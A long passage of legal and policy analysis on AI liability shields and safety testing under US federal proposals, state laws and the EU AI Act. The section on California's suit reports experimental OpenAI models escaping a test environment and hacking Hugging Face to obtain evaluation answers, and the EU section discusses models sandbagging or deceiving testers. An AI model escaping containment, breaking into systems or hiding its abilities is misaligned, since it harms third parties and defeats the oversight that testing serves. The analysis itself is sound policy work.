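The statute, *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (United States Code, 2023), covers products, services and software made or bought "for the specific purpose" of preventing or detecting terrorism, or of limiting the harm it causes. DHS can give these technologies two main levels of protection.

**Designation** caps the seller's total liability for an attack at the amount of liability insurance DHS requires it to carry. DHS can't require more insurance than the seller can buy while keeping the product affordable. Suppose DHS requires $100 million of insurance and the product's failure contributes to $1 billion of losses. The victims together can recover at most $100 million from the seller. They can't win punitive damages, and the court subtracts whatever they receive from other sources, such as their own insurance. These protections last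 five to eight years and are renewable, according to Haynes Boone's *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*.

When DHS decides whether to designate a product, it considers the evidence that the product works, the size of the seller's possible liability, and whether the seller would probably keep the product off the market without protection.

**Certification** adds the "government contractor defense". Judges created this defense for companies that built equipment to the government's specifications and warned it of the dangers they knew about. Under the SAFETY Act, a court must presume that the defense applies, even if the buyer was a private business. A plaintiff can defeat the presumption only with evidence that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in submitting information to DHS during its review. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on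 the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) confirms that designation alone doesn't provide this defense.

In practice, this presumption is close to immunity, although it is rebuttable under the statute. Expert testimony that a certified bomb detector was badly designed would not help rebut it.

Both levels apply only after an "act of terrorism", and the Secretary of Homeland Security determines what counts as one. The attack must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (or to certain American aircraft or ships), and involve methods meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The definition doesn't include a political motive.

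The best-known attempt to use the statute followed the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017, when a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel fired on a music festival and killed 60 people. Victims blamed MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel and the festival site. DHS had never approved any MGM product or service, but it had certified the services of Contemporary Services Corporation, which provided security at the festival. In 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing. It argued that the SAFETY Act replaces all claims over such an attack with a single federal claim, which victims can bring only against the seller of the approved service, not against a customer like MGM.

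The statute's wording gives this argument some support, but DHS had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM later agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million, and no court ruled on the argument. If Congress wrote a similar law for AI, companies that only used an approved model might make the same argument, even if nobody had reviewed how they used it.

### Would the same review work for AI models?

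Some AI products could already qualify, such as software that detects intruders in a computer network. If the secretary classified the hospital attack as terrorism, the company that sold the hospital its security software might be protected. The developer of the model that wrote the worm wouldn't be, because it didn't supply the model to defend the hospital.

Before certifying a product under the SAFETY Act, DHS must conduct a "comprehensive review of the design" and decide whether the product will perform as intended, matches its specifications, and is safe for its intended use. These criteria suit a bomb detector, because testers can hide explosives in suitcases and count how many the machine finds. They would suit frontier models less well if Congress extended the statute to them, because the danger from a frontier model comes largely from uses the developer never intended. A model could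 perform as intended for every honest customer and still help a criminal write a computer worm.

The seller also does the safety and hazard analyses and sends them to DHS. The department could therefore certify a model based on an evaluation that failed to bring out its full abilities, and the certificate would protect the developer as long as it had reported its results honestly. The presumption would apparently survive even if the developer discovered the dangerous ability a month after certification, because only misconduct during the review defeats it. A Texas plaintiff, by contrast, can argue that the government's standard was inadequate. A five-to-eight-year term would also be far too long, because evidence about cyber abilities can go out of date within months.

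The case for protecting AI developers is also weaker. Congress intended the SAFETY Act to encourage companies to sell products they might otherwise have withheld, but frontier developers already release their models without protection from liability. The worry that lawsuits make developers restrict useful abilities might justify protecting sales to network defenders, but it is a poor reason to protect a developer whose model helped an attacker.

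The SAFETY Act's insurance requirement would transfer better to AI. It guarantees some money for victims, which Illinois's SB 3444 does not. But the victims of a very large attack might receive only a small part of their losses, since the cap on liability depends on how much insurance the market will sell, not on how much harm the product could do.

### The federal AI proposals

Congress can preempt state AI statutes and tort claims separately. If it preempted only SB 53, California could no longer make developers publish safety frameworks, but the patient's family could still sue for negligence. Preempting only the negligence claim would prevent the family from recovering damages for negligence, but the developer would still have to publish its framework.

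| Proposal | Required evaluation | Effect on tort suits | Effect on state AI laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (June 2025) | None, but the developer must describe its own evaluation methods | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals use the product | Leaves frontier safety laws in place | In a Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Developer's own risk assessments and twice-yearly outside audits | Shield for auditors | Three-year preemption of laws specifically regulating model development | Discussion draft, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
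| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developer's own assessments, yearly compliance audits, and independent assessments of the largest developers | No shield for developers, near-immunity for licensed assessors | Preempts state duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | In House committees |
| Senate duty-of-care talks (September 2026) | Under negotiation | Unclear | Would override state AI laws | No published text |
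| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Periodic evaluations by registered outside evaluators | No known shield against claims for damages | Preempts frontier safety laws and limits state orders to suspend a model | Under revision by Anthropic |

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from lawsuits when a licensed professional uses their product for a client and the product makes an error. Suppose a doctor gives a patient ten times the correct dose because of a model's error, and the patient dies. The family could sue the doctor but not a developer that had met the bill's conditions.

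The bill would not protect the developer in the hospital case, because the man who wrote the worm wasn't a professional serving a client. The worm also worked, so it wasn't an "error," which the bill defines as output that is false, misleading or incomplete, or as a failure to do what the product is supposed to do.

To qualify, a developer must publish the instructions that shape the product's behavior and a "model card", a document describing the product's training data, evaluation methods, performance and limitations. It must also tell professionals about the product's known failures. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". This condition applies to the description, not the testing, so a developer could qualify by describing a weak test in detail. It also makes industry custom the standard, which Hand refused to do in *The T. J. Hooper*.

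A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers "a new and material failure mode". It loses the immunity only if a missing update causes a later injury. A developer that doesn't look for failures will discover fewer and have less to update, which gives it an incentive not to look. The bill limits this incentive by excluding recklessness and willful misconduct from the immunity, but the immunity would still cover ordinary carelessness in testing.

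Lummis has denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity", citing its disclosure requirements and professionals' responsibility for their own advice, according to the Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). Her denial is accurate, since the bill covers only professional use and preserves claims for fraud. But it would expressly preempt state-law claims by clients injured by an error. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still before the Senate Commerce Committee.

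### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks much like California's. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that independent verification organizations (IVOs) like those in California's SB 813 would audit large developers twice a year, and that the draft would shield the IVOs from liability.

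Most critics objected that the draft would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said this would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The preemption wording fits statutes like SB 53 much better than negligence law, which applies to everyone and doesn't specifically regulate AI.

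Obernolte and Trahan then turned one part of the draft into a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that they introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years publish a framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and have more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO.

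An IVO would have a more demanding job than the auditors in Illinois, because it would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. It would report at least every six months and could examine the developer's records and systems. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, and would have to revoke an IVO's license if technological change made its methods obsolete. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to report it within seven days. Under these rules, UK AISI's March 2026 findings about token budgets could have forced an IVO to reconsider a cyber evaluation it had accepted in 2025.

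The bill also covers the developer's worm test more clearly than SB 53 does. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes giving people help with a "cyber weapon" that isn't publicly available, even if a human directs the attack. It has the same thresholds as SB 53 for deaths, injuries and property damage, but a worm that spreads between hospitals could plausibly reach them.

The IVO must decide whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This resembles Hand's formula, but Hand compared the cost of a particular precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and $10 billion in harm, and the developer left out a $2 million safeguard that would have halved the harm. The model could satisfy the bill's standard, but leaving out the safeguard would be negligent under Hand's formula.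 A favorable assessment would therefore be good evidence for a developer, particularly about the quality of its testing, but it would not settle whether the developer took reasonable care.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to lawsuits

The bill protects licensed IVOs from suits over the catastrophic risks of models they assessed, but it gives developers no immunity, presumption or affirmative defense. The only exception to the IVOs' protection is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules can't be found to have committed willful misconduct, and the plaintiff can't demand documents until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal.

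Without this protection, a small testing company might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But the immunity also removes one reason to test thoroughly, so the main remaining incentive is the threat of losing a license. An IVO would lose its license if a client failed to control its risks, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This rule gives IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses, as long as the government enforces it.

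The bill's section on state laws bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't "new" because they were in force before the bill, but the clause would then block much less than its sponsors intended.

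A developer might also use this section against the patient's family. It covers any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", and the Supreme Court has often read "requirement" to include tort duties, as it did in *Riegel*. A claim that the developer failed to warn people about what its model could do would be most at risk, because it concerns disclosure. A claim of careless testing would be much safer, because the developer's own testing isn't one of the three areas.

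The family would have a strong reply to both arguments. The bill preserves "generally applicable" laws and requirements that don't target AI developers, and negligence law fits that description. Congress could remove the remaining doubt with an express savings clause for tort claims, like the ones in the state laws the bill would displace.

If the FRONTIER Act replaced SB 53, the family might have better evidence, because the largest developers would have to publish redacted versions of their IVOs' reports. The bill exempts reports held by the government from public records requests, but the family could still demand the developer's copies in discovery, as under SB 53.

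LegiScan lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that no AI bill approved by a House committee over the summer had reached the floor.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In September 2026 the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says the bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters,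 2026) says they were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

The senators haven't published the bill's text, so it is unclear whether the federal duty of care, enforced by the Commerce Department, would replace the separate duty that applies in negligence suits. If the bill left tort claims alone, a developer's failure to prove it had taken reasonable steps could help an injured family's case. A developer that satisfied the commerce secretary might not have to face a jury if the bill made the federal duty exclusive.

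Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and released her own principles in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that under her plan, NIST would set standards, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. The plan has no legislative text and does not specify penalties.

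Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill of its own, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but could not make payment depend on a favorable result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, without a license or any minimum standard. Bullock expects they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Such an evaluation would be much weaker evidence of reasonable care than an assessment by a licensed IVO, and a plaintiff could argue this to the jury.

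Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a dangerous model. The draft would preempt the same state frontier laws as the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim reports that the draft's wording would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The family in the hospital case might still win damages, even if no state court could order the developer to withdraw the model.

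An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft followed policies the company had advocated since June (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). But after the criticism, the company said the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

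A draft bill from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would add to developers' liability instead of shielding them from it. Its contents list includes a federal evaluation program, new liability for developers, and a federal right to sue. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes it as unlikely to advance in its current form.

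The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed will expire. On November 24, Vedomosti, a Russian newspaper, reported that Republicans were trying to lock in light regulation of AI before the new, Democratic Congress meets. Whether that plan affects tort claims will depend on its wording.

### The September 2026 dispute over liability

On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government shouldn't give AI labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He said the labs wanted to slow down together in return for "a waiver on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

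Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a different public request days earlier. In an essay, he urged companies to slow the development of frontier models and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed the plan to slow down.

A waiver for conversations between rival companies is an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. If several labs agreed to delay their next models, a regulator or customer might accuse them of illegally limiting competition. The exemption would protect them from that accusation, but it would give the hospital developer no defense if the patient's family sued. The Great American AI Act draft would provide one such exemption by extending a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability.

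Bessent may have confused the two kinds of protection or known of private requests for a broader exemption. Neither Bracken nor Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) quotes a company asking that month for protection from injury claims. The closest public example was OpenAI's support for SB 3444 in April, but the company had disowned that bill's safe harbor in May.

Bessent refused an exemption mainly because, he said, the best way to guarantee safety is that "the creators are liable for what ...". He also said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted, so they didn't need the government to take responsibility for them. In a television interview on September 21, he mocked the idea of warning about a 10% chance of extinction while asking for a liability shield, calling it "good business for them, bad business for the American people". Pringle attributes the warning to Evan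 Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance at no more than 10%.

Liability is a poor safeguard against the disaster in Bessent's example, since nobody could sue after an extinction. Even a much smaller catastrophe could cost more than a developer can pay. His argument is stronger for a case like the hospital attack, where the developer could afford the damages and would have saved money by testing properly. It also applies more directly to an unconditional exemption, his "blank check", than to one a developer must earn through testing. Whether a conditional exemption would make developers more careful depends on how good the required tests are.

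## Defenses against regulators in Texas, Utah, Colorado and California

Federal protection is still a proposal, but Texas and Utah already give companies defenses that depend partly on testing. These defenses work only against the state, so they can save a company from a penalty but don't stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

### Texas: protection for discovering a violation

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. The policy site Tech Policy Press describes it as regulating how people use AI, not how powerful the models are. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which contains the act's text, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It also bans certain sexual content. Only the attorney general can sue under the act.

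Most of these bans require intent, so careless testing rarely breaks the law. The developer in the hospital example didn't intend anyone to write a worm. The act also protects a company when someone else uses its system in a forbidden way, so the developer would have a defense against the state even if it had done no testing.

A court can't hold a defendant liable if it "discovers a violation" in one of these ways:

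- feedback from someone who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company also substantially complies with a recognized risk framework

The act names NIST's Generative AI Profile, a guide to managing the risks of systems that produce text or images, as one such framework. Complying with the profile isn't a defense by itself, and a company that finds the violation through testing doesn't need to comply with it to have a defense.

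A company could discover its own intentional violation, most likely when the company is large and its managers don't know what one team has done. For example, if a team builds a hiring tool to reject older applicants and the company's red team notices the pattern, the company could then use the defense.

The act requires the company to discover the violation but doesn't expressly require the company to fix it. On a literal reading, the company could keep selling the tool. A court would probably resist this reading, perhaps by treating each later sale as a new violation that the company already knew about. The act also doesn't say when the company must discover the violation. Even a letter from the attorney general might count as feedback from a person "who believes a violation has occurred", which would protect every defendant. A court would almost certainly look for a narrower reading.

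A separate provision lets a company avoid a lawsuit by fixing the violation. The attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing, and can't sue if the company cures the violation in that time and states in writing that it has done so, documented how, and changed its internal policies where necessary. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, plus up to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

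The act also creates a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". Every defendant gets this presumption, even one that never ran a test, so it gives nobody a reason to test.

In a private suit, complying with the act wouldn't even trigger the Texas product liability presumption, which depends on federal standards.

### Utah: protection for following a filed policy

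Utah's law is much narrower, covering only chatbots that offer something like therapy. The summary of the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) refers to "rebuttable presumptions" for suppliers that comply with the bill's policy requirements. But the section itself, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, creates an affirmative defense, so the supplier must prove that it met every condition.

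The supplier must have written a policy, put it into practice and filed it with the state. It must also have complied with the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation. Its records must describe the underlying models, the training data, its handling of users' data, its compliance with federal health privacy rules, and its continuing work on accuracy, reliability, fairness and safety.

The policy must describe 15 procedures, such as involving licensed therapists in development and responding in real time when a user is in physical danger. Another is testing the chatbot before release and regularly afterward to ensure that its output is no riskier for a user than therapy with a licensed human.

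That is a more demanding standard than any in SB 53 or Illinois's SB 3444, because it concerns the product's safety and not just the company's promises. But the law doesn't explain how to measure the risk of human therapy, and it sets no minimum number of test conversations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one of every 5,000 conversations. A test of 200 conversations would miss the problem about 96% of the time, while a test of 15,000 would find it about 95% of the time. A supplier could write either test into its policy. The state could argue that the smaller one doesn't "ensure" anything. But the section doesn't require an official to approve the policy when the supplier files it, so the state might not raise that argument until after someone had complained.

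The defense applies only when the state or another party accuses the supplier of unlawful or unprofessional conduct, such as practicing without a license, under Utah's rules for licensed occupations. It doesn't cover a negligence claim by the family of a user who died, or violations of the other chatbot rules in H.B. 452, such as the duty to disclose certain information to users.

### Colorado: a presumption that never took effect

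Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In a suit by the attorney general, a court would have presumed that a company took reasonable care if it had carried out the act's other duties. Developers would have had to document their systems and disclose known risks, and companies using the systems would have had to run risk-management programs and assess the systems' impact every year. The attorney general could still have rebutted the presumption with evidence that the company was careless.

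The act also contained an affirmative defense much like the one in Texas, but stricter. The company had to cure the violation as well as discover it, and it had to comply with NIST's risk framework or a similar one no matter how it discovered the violation.

No company used either protection. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed he would not enforce it that summer. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

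ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Without that duty, the old presumption has no purpose. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, mainly over consumer disclosures and record-keeping. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. This protection depends on how the developer sells its system, so better testing does not strengthen it.

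Goodwin still expects businesses to use governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). That is sensible advice, but under the new law such a framework is only evidence of reasonable care.

### Finding problems or having a process

| Protection | How a company earns it | Must it fix the problem? | Does more testing add protection? |
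|---|---|---|---|
| Texas discovery defense | Discovers a violation | Not expressly | Yes, if it reveals more violations |
| Texas cure period | Fixes a violation within 60 days of a notice | Yes | No |
| Utah defense | Files a policy, follows it and keeps records | As its policy requires | Only up to what the policy promises |
| Colorado presumption (never in force) | Carries out the act's other duties | As those duties require | Only up to what the act required |
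| Colorado discovery defense (never in force) | Discovers and cures a violation, and follows a risk framework | Yes | Yes, if it reveals more violations |

A defense for finding and fixing problems, like Colorado's discovery defense, rewards deeper testing more than a process defense like Utah's. Suppose a chatbot has ten faults, each of which breaks a rule, and a small test finds three of them while a large test finds nine. Under Colorado's defense, a company that fixed what it found would be protected for three faults after the small test and nine after the large one. Under a process defense, it would get the same protection from either test, as long as its policy required only the small one.

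A discovery defense can be unfair to a careful company. A company that ran the large test but missed the tenth fault would have no defense if the state sued over that fault, even though no reasonable company would have found it. A process defense would protect that company. Colorado's original act let the company use both, relying on the discovery defense for the faults it found and on the presumption for the one it missed.

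The cure period in Texas weakens the incentive to test. A company that never looks for violations can wait for the attorney general's letter, fix the violations it identifies within 60 days, and pay no penalty. Testing mainly adds protection against violations the company couldn't cure in time. Test records can also hurt the company. After a consumer complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and a list of known limitations, and a private plaintiff can request similar records in discovery.

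None of these defenses would reward a frontier developer for finding a dangerous ability, because none of these laws prohibits having a model that can, for example, write a computer worm. A legislature could adapt the idea by protecting developers that find such an ability before release and add a safeguard that independent testers can't get past. Illinois's SB 3444 would have done nearly the opposite.

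### Can a developer rely on its own framework in California?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The penalty provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A developer facing that charge has a complete defense if it proves that it followed its framework, even if the framework promised only a weak test.

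The same provision also covers developers that make forbidden false statements, fail to publish the required documents or fail to report serious incidents. Following the framework is not a defense to those charges. The attorney general could also argue that a framework is too vague to meet the law's requirements, but that would be difficult while California hasn't settled how much detail a framework needs. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others lists the level of detail among the choices the state still has to make.

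A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, says the law sets a very low floor. Companies choose their own rules and can revise them, but can't break them or lie about them.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to meet even that minimum (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and rated its cybersecurity risk "High" under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards against misalignment, meaning behavior such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. It said OpenAI didn't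 appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

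Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the attorney general could ask a judge to treat a framework the same way. But judges are reluctant to impose penalties for breaking a rule that a defendant could reasonably have understood differently, so an ambiguous framework might protect a developer better than a clear one.

Even on OpenAI's reading, its defense depended on a capability evaluation. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that its internal experts agreed. But it said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

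OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the associated safeguards anyway. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but it concluded that the model fell short of that threshold and needed no extra safeguards. SB 53 doesn't specify how a developer should treat unclear results. When a framework requires a safeguard only above a certain score, an evaluation that fails to bring out the model's full ability can remove the duty to add the safeguard, and the developer can then truthfully say that it followed its framework.

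The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed, so nobody has tested OpenAI's reading in court.

In September the Midas Project made a simpler allegation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May, in which it promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied. It also said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

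This complaint looks harder to answer because it doesn't depend on a disputed test result. OpenAI could say it assigned the tiers internally, but SB 53 also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so evaluations under it couldn't fill that gap.

### The state's suit over the Hugging Face attack

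California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under older and broader laws. In July, experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents were involved. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the incident, and OpenAI itself had asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

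The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. This amount is far below SB 53's maximum penalty, but the total could be large if the court counts many violations.

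The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests. If OpenAI can show that it followed those policies, it will have a good defense to part of these allegations, but not to the nuisance claim, because a company can follow its own rules and still endanger the public. California law protects conduct that a statute expressly authorizes from nuisance claims, but SB 53 only requires a developer to follow its own framework and doesn't authorize whatever the framework allows.

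OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

The models were taking a cybersecurity evaluation when they escaped, and Hugging Face concluded that they broke in to find the answers. The state objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards during experiments. Careful testers also do this to measure a model's full ability. A developer that tests more deeply to protect itself from claims over a released model therefore risks new liability for the test, unless it can keep the model contained. In Texas, however, the attorney general can't collect a penalty under the 2026 act for a system that a company hasn't yet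 deployed.

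## European Union: compliance under the AI Act and the new product liability rules

SB 53 lets a developer choose its own tests and then requires it to carry them out. The European Union's AI Act instead requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art", and a code of practice explains what that means for elicitation. A developer that satisfies the European regulator may still have to compensate people its model injures, no matter how careful it was, under a separate EU law on defective products that applies from December 9, 2026.

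Suppose the hospital is in Germany. An American developer first offers its model in the EU in January 2027, after testing it for cyberattack ability with a budget of 2 million tokens per task. In September a man uses the model to write the worm, and the patient dies.

### The duty to evaluate

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). According to *Recital 114*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, this should happen before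 the model first goes on the market.

The Act doesn't specify tasks, token budgets or numbers of attempts. It leaves those details to a code of practice and, eventually, technical standards.

### What following the code is worth

Developers may rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 55. They don't have to sign it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can show compliance in other appropriate ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

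The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer that carries out every measure therefore has a good defense, but the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, could still find a violation. Signing the code may also reduce a fine, since the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the code when setting the amount.

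A harmonized standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give developers more than the code does. Under Article 55, a developer that meets one gets a "presumption of conformity", so the Commission must treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. No harmonized standard for evaluating general-purpose models appears to exist yet, so developers have only the code. The presumption concerns compliance with the AI Act and isn't a defense to a claim for compensation.

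### What the code demands on elicitation

The code is much more specific about elicitation than any of the American laws. Developers that sign it must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimize the risk of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. The code's examples include fine-tuning and adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds and tools.

It also requires testers, at a minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model and to test it the way people are expected to use it, including with the tools it will have. The hospital developer would have trouble meeting the first requirement, because even someone with modest skills can pay for more than 2 million tokens.

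Evaluation teams must have enough time, staff and computing power to run long evaluations and repeat them. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Teams should also have access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

Even a good test can miss something, so the code requires a safety margin. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for the chance that the test didn't bring out the model's full abilities, and for improvements in those abilities after the test. Suppose it considers a model dangerous once it solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 18%. The developer can't treat the two-point gap as proof of safety if a larger testing budget might have raised the score by ten points.

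The code still leaves a lot of room for argument because it gives no token budget or number of attempts, and what counts as "state of the art" changes over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' published practices with these rules. Its examples include flexible token limits in cyber tests and results based on five attempts in weapons-related tests. A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time would fail all five attempts about 90% of the time.

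### Who checks the testing

Before releasing a model, the developer must send the AI Office a report describing how it elicited the model's abilities and scored the results. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. An official could therefore see that the testers had stopped at 2 million tokens, which a published summary might omit.

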